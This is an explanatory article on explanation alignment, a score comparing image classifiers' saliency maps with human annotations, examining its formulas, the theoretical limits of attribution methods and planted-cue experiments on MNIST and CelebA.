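# Explanation alignment as a test of whether models reason differently

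## What explanation alignment measures and how it is computed

Explanation alignment measures how closely the parts of an input that a machine-learning model appears to rely on match the parts that people consider relevant. The score is used mostly for image classifiers. Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2024) named it in *Explanation Alignment* and proposed that developers report it alongside accuracy, as a measure of how often a model decides "for the right reasons".

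Accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model labels correctly. It does not show which features the model used to label them. Suppose nearly every photograph of an electric locomotive in a dataset also shows railway tracks. A classifier that responds to the locomotive and one that responds to the tracks will be about equally accurate on those photographs, and testing on more photographs from the same source will not distinguish them. The tracks are a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what defines the label. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar real case in a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classifier labelled an electric locomotive correctly, but the surrounding tracks appeared to matter to the prediction.

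To catch such a model using accuracy alone, a developer has to guess the cue and then build a second test set without it. Explanation alignment is appealing largely because it requires no guess. It also offers a way to compare models with nearly equal accuracy. Bang and colleagues found large differences in the score among such models and interpreted them as differences in reasoning. Whether that interpretation is sound depends partly on what goes into the score.

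### Saliency maps

A saliency map, also called an attribution map, gives each part of an input a score meant to show how much that part mattered to the model's output. The parts are pixels or patches in a photograph and words in a text. A saliency method is a procedure that produces such maps. Dozens exist, but three are enough to show how they work. In the formulas below, x is the image and s(x) is the score the model computes for one class, such as "dog", before it converts its class scores into probabilities.

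Vanilla Gradients comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. For pixel p with colour channels k, the saliency is

M(p) = maxₖ |∂s(x)/∂xₚₖ|

A pixel gets a high value if a tiny change in its colour would change the class score a lot. The idea comes from linear models, s(x) = w·x + b, where the size of each weight in w shows how much its pixel affects the score. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. One backward pass through the network computes the whole map.

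Grad-CAM works further inside the model. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, layer after layer, and each filter produces a grid of responses called a feature map. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps Aₖ of the last convolutional layer, with Z grid positions i, and compute

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ ∂s/∂Aₖ(i), then G(i) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i))

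A location gets a high value when the filters that raise the class score respond strongly there. Taking the maximum of each value and zero discards evidence against the class. The map is coarse (14 by 14 cells for two of the networks in the original work), so software enlarges it to the size of the image.

Occlusion goes back to Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, who wanted to know whether a classifier really locates the object or just uses its surroundings. For a region U,

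O(U) = s(x) − s(x with U replaced by a neutral value)

so a region gets a high value if covering it lowers the class score. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square over the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, that probability dropped when the square hid the dog's face, and the model's top answer became "tennis ball". The procedure is slow, because every position of the square takes another run of the model. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) puts the cost of such methods at up to hours for a single image, and adds that the result depends strongly on how many features one removes at a time.

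These methods can give different results for the same model and all be correct. Suppose a score rises with the brightness of one pixel and then levels off, s(x) = min(x, 1), and the pixel has brightness 2. The gradient is 0, because a small change in brightness doesn't change the score. Occlusion with black gives 1 − 0 = 1. Both results are correct because they measure the effects of different changes to the input. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) make a related distinction in *EXSUM* between a gradient or occlusion score, which mathematically describes one aspect of a model's behaviour, and "importance", which is an interpretation that people add. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the field in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions and that a map has meaning only relative to them.

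Occlusion is the closest of the three to what most people mean when they say a model uses something. Here, a model relies on a feature if its output changes when the feature changes. Occlusion tests this by making one crude change to the feature and measuring the effect on the output.

### Human references

Measuring explanation alignment also requires a human reference, which is a record of what people look at or consider relevant. The common forms of this reference capture rather different things.

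Most studies of photographs use annotations that large datasets already contain. ImageNet supplies bounding boxes, which are rectangles drawn around the labelled object and so include some background at the corners. Other datasets have object masks that follow the outline, and Boggust and colleagues used outlines of the skin lesion for a melanoma classifier. Where no suitable annotation exists, researchers derive one. Bang and colleagues treated the bright pixels as the reference for handwritten digits, and for a model that detects smiles they built a region around two annotated points at the corners of the mouth. For text, the reference is a set of highlighted words or sentences, such as the sentences about aroma in a beer review.

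*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) instead used eye-tracking maps, which show where people looked in pictures from a fine-grained recognition dataset, chest X-rays and faces. These maps at least come from people looking at the images, whereas a box or outline records only where the object is, not which pixels led the person who drew it to recognise a dog. Even gaze is indirect evidence, since a person may look at a region without using it. Bang and colleagues concede that any choice of reference is subjective. People can recognise a smile from the eyes or cheeks as well as the mouth, and a model that uses the eyes or cheeks will score badly against a reference that marks only the mouth.

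### From a map to a score

*Explanation Alignment* uses N images, each with a human mask H, a grid in which relevant pixels are 1 and all others are 0. For each image, Bang and colleagues compute the model's saliency map, with values between 0 and 1, using either Vanilla Gradients or Grad-CAM.

Next they turn the map into a salient region, R, by keeping the pixels above a threshold. For Grad-CAM they set the threshold at 0.5. Vanilla Gradients maps are noisier and no single value suited them all, so each map's threshold is one standard deviation above its mean. This choice was a matter of judgement, because a threshold at the mean left broad, unfocused regions, and one set two standard deviations above it left regions that were sometimes too small to evaluate.

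Then they compare R with H. One measure is IoU, intersection over union, the area that the two regions share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = |H ∩ R| / |H ∪ R|

IoU runs from 0, for regions with nothing in common, to 1, for identical ones. Its use for comparing salient regions with human ones comes from Shared Interest, a method that Boggust and colleagues designed to help analysts sort through thousands of saliency maps. Shared Interest also has two companion measures of the same overlap. Ground Truth Coverage, |H ∩ R| / |H|, is the share of the human region that is salient, and Saliency Coverage, |H ∩ R| / |R|, is the share of the salient region that lies inside the human one. When Saliency Coverage is high and Ground Truth Coverage is low, the model appears to use only part of the object, such as a dog's face. *Explanation Alignment* uses only IoU, which doesn't distinguish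 this case from others with the same score.

The second measure, the Pointing Game, uses no threshold. It checks whether the single most salient point falls inside H, giving 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. The pointing score is the share of inputs with a hit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced the measure in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* to compare saliency methods on the same network. They cued each method with the name of an object in the picture, allowed a margin of 15 pixels around the annotation, and averaged the hit rates over object categories. A pointing score has to be interpreted in light of the layout of the pictures. They reported that ignoring the model and always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5% on the PASCAL VOC07 dataset, where large central objects are common, and 27.7% on COCO, where scenes are more crowded. On VOC07 the gradient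 method scored between 76.0% and 79.3%, depending on the network.

The last step is an average. If Aᵢ is the IoU or the pointing result for image i,

EA = (1/N) Σᵢ Aᵢ

and EA is the model's explanation alignment, the average agreement between its saliency maps and the human reference over a dataset.

A small example shows how much the two measures can differ. It uses two saliency maps for an image of 4 by 4 pixels. The human mask covers the four pixels in the middle, marked here with asterisks.

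```
Map A                      Map B
0.9   0.1   0.1   0.1      0.1   0.1   0.1   0.1
0.1   0.6*  0.6*  0.1      0.1   0.1*  0.1*  0.1
0.1   0.6*  0.1*  0.1      0.1   0.9*  0.1*  0.1
0.1   0.1   0.1   0.1      0.1   0.1   0.1   0.1
```

With a threshold of 0.5, map A has four salient pixels. Three are inside the mask, and the strongest is outside it, in the corner. The salient region and the mask share three pixels and together cover 4 + 4 − 3 = 5. Map B has one salient pixel, which is inside the mask, so the two regions share one pixel and together cover four.

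| | Salient pixels | Inside the mask | IoU | Ground Truth Coverage | Saliency Coverage | Pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 4 | 3 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Map B | 1 | 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1 |

The first map is far better aligned when measured by IoU, but the second is better aligned when measured by pointing. Bang and colleagues therefore report both measures. A model gets a low IoU if its salient region is a small but correct part of the object, and a single stray pixel can change a pointing result from 1 to 0.

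The choice of threshold can also change the IoU, even when the model stays the same. In map A the mean is about 0.24 and the standard deviation about 0.26, so a threshold one standard deviation above the mean is 0.50, which keeps the same four pixels. At two standard deviations the threshold rises to 0.76, only the corner pixel remains, and IoU falls from 0.60 to 0.

One can avoid the threshold by comparing the maps as they are. Stefani and colleagues rescale the saliency map and the gaze map so that each sums to one, and then apply measures of similarity between distributions, among them the ordinary Pearson correlation. They also write the general form of the score in a way that makes its inputs explicit:

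A(f, Φ) = E[ sim( Φ(f, x), G ) ]

where f is the model, Φ the saliency method, G the human map for image x, sim a measure of similarity, and E the average over the data. The score belongs to the pair of model and method. A statement such as "this model has an alignment of 0.4" is incomplete until one adds the method, the reference and the similarity measure, and, where regions enter the comparison, the threshold.

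### Three meanings of "reasoning differently"

When two models get different scores, the claim that they reason differently could mean several things, and a saliency map is better evidence for some of them than for others. This section uses two classifiers that recognise apples as an example.

Two models may rely on different regions of an image, one on a fruit and the other on the wooden table under it. A saliency map could in principle show this difference because it records location. If covering the table changes one model's score but not the other's, the two models' occlusion maps will differ at the table.

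They may instead use different properties of the same region. Both may respond to the fruit, but one depends on its red colour and the other on its texture. A saliency map has only one number for each location, so it doesn't show which property of that location mattered. Vanilla Gradients also discards information about colour, because it takes the maximum over the colour channels without keeping which channel it came from. A sharp map may separate properties that occupy different pixels, such as an outline and a surface, but a 14 by 14 Grad-CAM map often will not, and a mask of the whole apple counts both as inside. Bang and colleagues note that a model could look only at the apple's colour, because every apple in its training data was red, and still have high alignment. They offer this as a possible reason why some well-aligned models have low accuracy.

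Finally, the two models may compute the same function by different internal steps. For example, one network could compute (a + b)² by adding first and then squaring, while another computes a² + 2ab + b² term by term. Their outputs are equal for every input, and so are their derivatives, which are both 2(a + b) with respect to a. Vanilla Gradients therefore gives both networks the same map, and so does occlusion, which uses only outputs. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) requires attribution methods to give the same attributions to networks that compute the same function, and calls this requirement implementation invariance. A method that meets it cannot distinguish two models that differ only in their internal steps.

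Grad-CAM, by contrast, reads a layer inside the network, so its map can change even when the network's function does not. Suppose a network's class score is the average of its last feature map, and an added convolution shifts this map by one cell, with cells that leave at one edge re-entering at the other. The average is the same for every image, so the function has not changed, but the Grad-CAM map moves by one cell and the pointing result may flip. This sensitivity is not an advantage for detecting different internal steps, because the map moves while the score depends on the image exactly as before. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) warns that without implementation invariance, attributions may carry information about architecture, and *Explaining Explanations* (2020) describes such information as concerning unimportant aspects of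 a model's structure.

Some researchers would not call a difference in internal steps a difference in reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found that much work on explanations relies on what they call the Model Assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They describe the assumption but do not defend it. It also helps little with models that are only known to be equally accurate, because such models can make different predictions. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of images may have no errors in common and so disagree on 20% of the images.

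### Faithfulness and plausibility

A saliency map is evidence about a model's reasoning only if it represents the model correctly. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually drives the model's output. Plausibility is the degree to which it looks right to people, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with an invented system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

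They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement or human labels. People cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who understood the model that well would not need the explanation, and labels introduce assumptions about what the model should do. Explanation alignment is entirely a comparison with human labels, so by this standard a high score establishes only that a model's saliency maps are plausible on average. Concluding that the model relies on the regions people consider relevant also requires assuming that the maps are faithful, and the score provides no evidence for that.

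Boggust and colleagues treated the faithfulness of saliency methods as a separate issue, which was reasonable for a tool that helps an analyst browse maps but is harder to justify when the score ranks models. Zhang and colleagues varied the saliency method on a fixed network, so they counted a low pointing score against the method. Bang and colleagues count a low score against the model, because they hold the method fixed. The arithmetic is nearly the same, and a low score alone does not show whether the method or the model is at fault.

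Bang and colleagues recommend using the same saliency method for every model. This removes one source of confusion, but the method may still be more faithful to some models than to others, and there is no agreed way to check. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they can assess faithfulness only through proxies, and the conclusions from those proxies can vary across tasks and models.

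## What follows mathematically from a difference in scores

If two models differ in explanation alignment, their saliency maps must differ, and for IoU one can even say by how much. Let R₁ and R₂ be the salient regions of two models on the same image, and H the human mask. The quantity 1 − IoU, known as the Jaccard distance, obeys the triangle inequality just as ordinary distance does, so

1 − IoU(R₁, R₂) ≥ |IoU(R₁, H) − IoU(R₂, H)|

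The inequality still holds after averaging over images. Two models that score 0.5 and 0.3 therefore have salient regions at least 0.2 apart on average. For the Pointing Game, scores of 0.9 and 0.7 mean that the most salient point differs on at least 20% of the images. It is harder to infer a difference between the models from a difference between their maps.

### Different maps from identical predictions

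Another name for the class score s(x) is the logit. The softmax function turns the logits f₁, …, f_C of the C classes into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function g(x) to every logit. Since exp(fᵢ + g) = exp(fᵢ) exp(g), the factor exp(g) multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator, and cancels. All probabilities stay the same for every possible image, and with them the predicted labels, the accuracy and the training loss. But the gradient of each logit, its list of derivatives with respect to the pixels, becomes

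∇(fᵢ + g) = ∇fᵢ + ∇g

Nothing restricts g except that it needs a derivative, so at any given image the new gradient can be anything at all.

An example with two pixels and two classes shows the effect on the score. The human reference is pixel 1.

| | Original model | Shifted model, g = 5x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Dog logit | x₁ | x₁ + 5x₂ |
| Cat logit | 0 | 5x₂ |
| Probability of dog | 1 / (1 + exp(−x₁)) | 1 / (1 + exp(−x₁)) |
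| Gradient of dog logit | (1, 0) | (1, 5) |
| Most salient pixel | 1 | 2 |
| Pointing score | 1 | 0 |

These gradients are the same for every image. If we divide each map by its largest value and keep the pixels above 0.5, IoU also falls from 1 to 0. This is the largest possible gap in explanation alignment, even though the two models give every image the same probabilities. Implementation invariance doesn't rule this out, because the two networks compute different logits and so count as different functions.

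The same shift can affect Grad-CAM. In many networks, the last step multiplies a vector of features h(x) by one weight vector per class. Adding a vector u to all of those weight vectors adds g(x) = u·h(x) to every logit, which changes the Grad-CAM weights but not the probabilities. Training does little to determine u. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the updates to the class weight vectors sum to zero at every step of plain gradient descent, so their average keeps its random initial value unless weight decay shrinks it.

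Why, then, do the gradients of ordinary networks look at all sensible? Srinivas and Fleuret start from an identity:

fᵢ = log pᵢ + log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The last term is the same for all classes. One can read it, up to a constant, as the log probability of the image under a model of images implicit in the classifier. On that reading, a logit's gradient reflects both what makes the image a dog rather than a cat and what makes it look like a typical image. Srinivas and Fleuret suspected that gradient maps look sensible when this implicit model resembles the real distribution of images.

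Srinivas and Fleuret tested the idea with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The ordinary network reached 78.0% accuracy. A version trained to bring the implicit model closer to the data reached 72.2%, one trained to push it away reached 74.9%, and one trained with a penalty on large gradients reached 76.6%. The version pushed away from the data had the noisiest maps, while the version brought closer and the one with the gradient penalty had maps that looked most like the objects. The networks did not make identical predictions, so this comparison isolates the effect less cleanly than the algebra does. In a more telling test, Srinivas and Fleuret used the maps from all four networks to pick out the pixels that mattered least to the ordinary network. The maps from the version brought closer to the data and the one with the gradient penalty identified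 these pixels better than the ordinary network's own maps. Part of what makes a gradient map good evidently comes from the images rather than the model's decisions.

There is a simple remedy for the shift itself, which is to differentiate a quantity that the shift cannot reach. For the log-probability,

∇ log pᵢ = ∇fᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ ∇fⱼ

Adding ∇g to every logit gradient changes the right-hand side by ∇g − Σⱼ pⱼ ∇g, which is zero because the probabilities sum to 1. In the example, both models therefore have the same log-probability gradient, (1 − p, 0), where p is the probability of dog. The difference between the two logits also has the same gradient in both models, (1, 0). In an occlusion test, blacking out pixel 2 when its brightness is 1 lowers the shifted dog logit by 5 but leaves the probability unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend that tests which delete pixels track probabilities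 or accuracy instead of logits.

Each remedy has a drawback. The gradient of the log-probability almost vanishes when a model is confident, and random noise from training can then dominate it. A logit difference doesn't shrink this way, but it requires choosing a rival class, and with a thousand classes the choice may matter. Anyone who publishes an alignment score should at least state which output the explanations are for. Sarpong and Commey include this in the first item of their reporting checklist, but their example for an image classifier is the logit of the predicted class, which the shift affects.

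### Different maps from nearly identical predictions

Choosing a better output solves the problem for models with exactly the same probabilities, but it helps much less when the probabilities are only very close. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this by adding a tiny sine wave of very high frequency to the loss. In the two-pixel example, changing the logit difference from x₁ to x₁ + 0.001 sin(10,000x₂) moves no value by more than 0.001, but at x₂ = 0 the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (1, 10), so the most salient pixel changes again. People can also deliberately alter a model's maps while keeping its accuracy.

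A gradient is better evidence about behaviour if it cannot change quickly from one input to the next. Suppose the gradients of two models each change by at most β per unit of distance, and that at some image they differ by a vector of length v. Moving the image a distance v/(2β) in the direction of that vector then changes the gap between the two outputs by at least v²/(4β). With v = 1 and β = 1, this is 0.25, a real difference in behaviour. For the sine wave, v is 10 but β is 100,000, so the guaranteed change is only 0.00025.

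Explanation alignment cannot use this guarantee, because rescaling the maps, or keeping only the position of the maximum, discards v. Gradients of (0.02, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.02) give opposite pointing results, even though the two models may respond almost identically to any change in the picture.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves that whether gradients are informative depends on how smooth the model is known to be. The user is assumed to know the model's output at x and a class of functions that the model belongs to. An explanation at x is informative if, for a random sample of other inputs, it can rule out some pattern of predictions that this knowledge allows. Gradients are completely uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions, even with a limit on the size of the gradient, because a function can be changed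 within a tiny neighbourhood of x to have the required gradient there without changing its predictions on the sample. If there is also a limit on how fast the gradient can change, the change to the function must extend to nearby inputs, and the gradient becomes informative.

Günther and colleagues prove that no finite number of gradient explanations is informative for the unrestricted classes, which matters for a score averaged over a dataset. Their framework covers tabular data, and they leave its implications for image classification to future work. It also sets a demanding standard, since it excludes a function only when an explanation contradicts it. A researcher may reasonably think that a trained network is unlikely to have a tiny bend at every test image, and so treat its maps as some evidence, though experiments are needed to show how strong. Günther and colleagues regard local explanations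 as useful heuristics for debugging and exploring data. But when two models differ in smoothness, the same kind of gradient map may be good evidence about only one of them.

### Equal scores from different reasoning

Inferring similar reasoning from similar scores fails for simpler reasons. An average IoU of 0.3 can come from 0.3 on every image, or from 0.6 on half of the images and 0 on the rest. A model with the second pattern might use the object in half of the images and the background in the other half. Publishing the distribution of scores would distinguish these two patterns, but it would not distinguish two models that score 0.6 on opposite halves of the dataset and 0 elsewhere, because their distributions would be identical.

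Zhou and colleagues show that individual attributions can differ widely from a simple summary of them. In a review that a sentiment classifier labelled correctly, the word "memorable" had an attribution of 0.48. Only 3.1% of words at least as positive had attributions that high or higher, and a range covering about 90% of them had to run from −0.01 to 1.

Bang and colleagues see an advantage in averaging because it accounts for one-off mistakes in the maps. This holds for random errors, but an error with a consistent direction, such as the 5 in the shifted model, remains however many images are averaged. Averaging attributions can also remove real information. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found that attributions for single inputs carried information about whether a feature inside a language model pushed the output up or down, and that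 averaging destroyed this information.

Two models can score equally on every image and still have salient regions that don't overlap. If the human mask covers four pixels, one model's salient region may be the upper two and the other's the lower two. Both regions have an IoU of 0.5 with the mask, but they share no pixels. By the triangle inequality, two salient regions are guaranteed to overlap only if their IoU scores sum to more than 1. With Vanilla Gradients, the ImageNet models that Bang and colleagues examined scored between 0 and 0.2, so any two of these scores sum to at most 0.4.

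Finally, a small calculation shows how models that use different properties of the same apple, as discussed earlier, can get equal alignment scores. Take two pixels inside a box drawn around an apple, x₁ on the fruit and x₂ just beyond its edge, with values that measure redness. The colour model computes x₁ + x₂, the amount of red, and the shape model computes x₁ − x₂, the contrast at the edge. Their gradients are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Vanilla Gradients takes absolute values, so both maps are (1, 1) and their alignment scores are always equal. If all apples in the data are (1, 0), all other objects are (0, 0), and both models answer "apple" when their output is above 0.5, their accuracy is also equal. The models disagree on a red wall, (1, 1), which the colour model calls an apple and the shape model doesn't.

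### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on how far more principled saliency methods that are complete and linear can restore the link between maps and behaviour. A method is complete if its attributions for an input add up to the model's output for that input minus its average output over a baseline, which may be a black image or a distribution of reference inputs. It is linear if the attributions for a sum of functions are the sum of each function's attributions, so in a model that is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, two popular methods, have both properties. Integrated Gradients accumulates gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, and SHAP averages the effect of fixing a feature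 over all combinations of the others.

The theorem concerns a user who looks at the attributions for an input x and decides whether a claim about the model's behaviour near x is true, for instance that raising a feature raises the output. The sensitivity of the user's decision rule is its lowest chance of answering yes among the models for which the claim is true, and its specificity is its lowest chance of answering no among the models for which the claim is false. A coin that lands on yes with probability q has sensitivity q and specificity 1 − q, which sum to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule based on complete and linear attributions achieves a higher sum. The proof requires a class of possible models rich enough to combine the behaviours in question near x with freely chosen values farther away. Piecewise linear functions with enough pieces meet this condition, and neural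 networks meet it easily. The proof also requires a baseline that lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood of x.

An image with one pixel is enough to show the idea of the proof. Let the pixel's brightness be t, with t = 1 in the image and t = 0 in a black baseline. Completeness requires the pixel's attribution to equal the model's output at t = 1 minus its output at t = 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Slope near t = 1 |
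|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: t | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: 3t up to 0.5, then 2 − t | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| C: 2t up to 0.5, then 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Brightening the pixel slightly raises the output of A, lowers that of B and leaves that of C unchanged. All three functions give the pixel an attribution of 1, so any rule based on the attribution must treat them alike, and any gain it makes on A is offset by an equal loss on B. Linearity extends the construction to many features, one function at a time. Attributions can also differ when behaviour near the image is the same. Raising A's output at t = 0 from 0 to 0.5, while changing A only where t is below 0.5, halves its attribution and leaves its behaviour near the image unchanged.

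The theorem therefore undermines any conclusion from Integrated Gradients or SHAP maps about how two models would respond to modest changes in a picture. It is a worst-case result, because sensitivity and specificity are minimums over the whole class, so it does not by itself prove that the maps mislead for a typical pair of trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues add an average-case result and tests on retrained networks to narrow that gap.

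The theorem does not cover the scores in *Explanation Alignment*, since neither Vanilla Gradients nor Grad-CAM is complete. Bilodeau and colleagues exempt the plain gradient when the neighbourhood is small enough, and the slopes in the table differ across the three models. Vanilla Gradients drops the sign, however, so it would distinguish C from A and B but not A from B. Occlusion is not complete in general either, but blacking out the pixel gives 1 for all three models, the same as the complete methods. This is correct if the user wants to know what happens when the pixel turns black. The theorem does not rule out that comparison, or any other in which the map measures the change the user wants to know about.

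*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that Bilodeau and colleagues rely on complicated functions, and shows that attributions to single features already fail for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. To illustrate the difficulty, let x₁ be 1 if a locomotive is visible and 0 if not, and let x₂ be the same for the tracks. One model computes x₁x₂, which requires both, and another computes max(x₁, x₂), which requires either. For a photograph that shows both, SHAP with an empty baseline gives each feature 0.5 in both models, because the total is 1 and the features play symmetric roles. The maps and alignment scores are identical, but only the first model fails when the tracks are missing. *Sum-of-Parts* proposes attributions to groups of features instead, and proves a positive result for them. Explanation alignment cannot currently represent such groups because its maps hold one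 number per pixel.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a case in which maps should differ. It considers the Rashomon set, which contains the models for one task whose performance is within a small tolerance of the best. When two features are strongly correlated and play symmetric roles, some models in this set rely more on one feature and some rely more on the other. A faithful ranking has to reverse between these models, so no ranking can be faithful, identical across the set and decisive about every pair of features. The proof takes four lines, and a computer has checked it. If the locomotive and the tracks nearly always appear together, a gap in explanation alignment between two equally good models may therefore come from maps that are accurate for both.

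An accurate map can still mislead readers about why a model uses a region. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that gradients, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and several other methods give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the label. Suppose a pixel on the object records signal plus lighting and a background pixel records only lighting. A good model subtracts the background pixel from the object pixel. Half of its map then falls on the background, so it scores worse than a cruder model that doesn't correct for the lighting. The map is right about what the model relies on, because the output does change with the background pixel, though the article counts this as a fault of the methods. The low score doesn't show that the model learned a spurious cue.

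Bilodeau and colleagues conclude from their theorems that a user should state exactly what they want to know about a model and then run the model repeatedly on relevant inputs. This can work better than elaborate attribution methods. Checking one saliency method against another is a weaker safeguard. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, agreement among attribution methods did not track their agreement with the effects of intervening directly on the model.

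## Experiments in which the right answer is known

The mathematics does not show how often the saliency maps of real, trained networks mislead. Researchers can test this by planting a cue in a dataset, training one model that learns it and another that does not, confirming without the maps which model learned it, and then checking whether the maps distinguish the two. Bang and colleagues ran two such experiments, which are their most direct evidence that a gap in explanation alignment reflects a difference in reasoning.

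### A coloured square and a hair-colour bias

The first experiment uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in white on black. Bang and colleagues added a 5-by-5-pixel coloured square to the top left corner of every image. In one version, the colour matched the digit, so every 0 had a red square and every 1 an orange one. In the other, the colours were random. They trained the same small convolutional network on each version and scored both models with Vanilla Gradients.

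| | Trained with random colours | Trained with matching colours |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when colours match the digit | 0.981 | 0.996 |
| Accuracy when colours are random | 0.981 | 0.461 |
| Pointing score on the digit | 0.699 | 0.048 |
| IoU with the digit | 0.294 | 0.087 |
| Pointing score on the square | 0.000 | 0.937 |
| IoU with the square | 0.001 | 0.222 |

On images with matching colours, the model that learned the cue is slightly more accurate, and only the alignment scores suggest a problem with it. The second row establishes the difference between the models. Randomising the colours changes only the cue, and it cuts the second model's accuracy by more than half while leaving the first model's unchanged, so it directly tests whether a model relies on the cue. The maps agree with this result but could not have replaced the test, because networks with identical predictions can have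 different maps.

The accuracy test also gives some idea of how much the second model relies on the colour. With random colours, a model that used only the colour would be right about 10% of the time. This model was right 46.1% of the time, so the digit still had a large influence. If the model followed either the colour or the digit on each image, and was always right when it followed the digit, then it followed the digit on about 40% of the images (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.46). The pointing scores suggest something closer to total dependence on the square, but they record only which pixel ranks first, so they cannot show a mixture of two influences.

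Colour was of no use to the first model, yet its most salient pixel missed the digit on 30% of the images. This is probably because the empty space beside a stroke also matters, since ink in the gaps of a 3 would make it an 8. The model's pointing score of 0.699 therefore doesn't measure the share of its decisions that were made for the right reasons.

In the second experiment, the task is to classify whether the person in a photograph from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, is smiling. Bang and colleagues kept only people with black or blond hair and built a training set in which black hair went with smiling and blond hair with not smiling, at a ratio of 100 to 1. The biased test set had the same pattern at 10 to 1. They fine-tuned ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, on this data and on balanced data. They produced the maps with Grad-CAM and used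 the mouth as the human reference.

| | Trained on balanced data | Trained on biased data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the biased test set | 0.918 | 0.936 |
| Accuracy on a balanced test set | 0.924 | 0.662 |
| Accuracy on the two common combinations | 0.908 and 0.912 | 0.997 and 0.998 |
| Accuracy on the two rare combinations | 0.950 and 0.920 | 0.150 and 0.470 |
| Pointing score on the mouth | 0.263 | 0.000 |
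| IoU with the mouth | 0.175 | 0.005 |

Failures on the rare combinations barely lower the overall accuracy, because ten of every eleven images in the biased test set show a common one. The altered test sets again reveal the true difference. They are weaker evidence than the random squares, because they compare photographs of different people instead of changing the hair in the same photograph. They therefore show only that the model depends on hair colour or on something correlated with it.

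They also conflict with part of what the maps suggest. Bang and colleagues conclude from the pointing score of 0 that the biased model never relies on the mouth. But a model that used only hair colour would get nearly all the rare combinations wrong, and this one got 15% of one and 47% of the other right. Errors in reading hair colour cannot explain this, because the model was almost always right on the common combinations. It must be using something about the smile, perhaps from the cheeks or eyes, or from the mouth in a way that Grad-CAM did not detect.

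The experiment is less convincing as evidence that the score finds biases nobody has guessed. A low score on the mouth does not clearly indicate a bias, because the balanced model's most salient point was on the mouth in only 26.3% of images, and one of three further models trained on balanced data also scored almost 0 there. The biased model's score looks bad only in comparison with a model trained without the bias, and building that model requires knowing about the bias.

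A model may not depend on a planted cue, which is another reason for the accuracy tests. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, re-examined a dataset of dogs and birds whose backgrounds matched the labels perfectly. Its creators had assumed that a correct map would highlight only the background, but a model trained on the dataset was accurate with the background alone, with the animal alone and with both.

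### The randomisation checks

Both saliency methods in these experiments had passed an older, more basic test. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend at all on what a network has learned. In the first check, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down (17 steps for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier), and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

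Vanilla Gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed in both checks. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Many of the maps looked like the output of an edge detector, a classical image filter that involves no model. However, on one of the four measures of similarity, the structural similarity index (SSIM), Grad-CAM's maps changed about as little as those of the two methods that failed.

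Random weights almost immediately scrambled the signs of the maps from Integrated Gradients and a simpler relative, the gradient multiplied by the input, but the outline of the object remained visible through many steps. A linear model with score w·x shows why. Gradient times input gives pixel p the value wₚxₚ, so if black is stored as 0, the whole map of an ordinary MNIST digit falls on the digit's strokes, whatever the weights are. Even an untrained network would then have a near-perfect pointing score on the digit.

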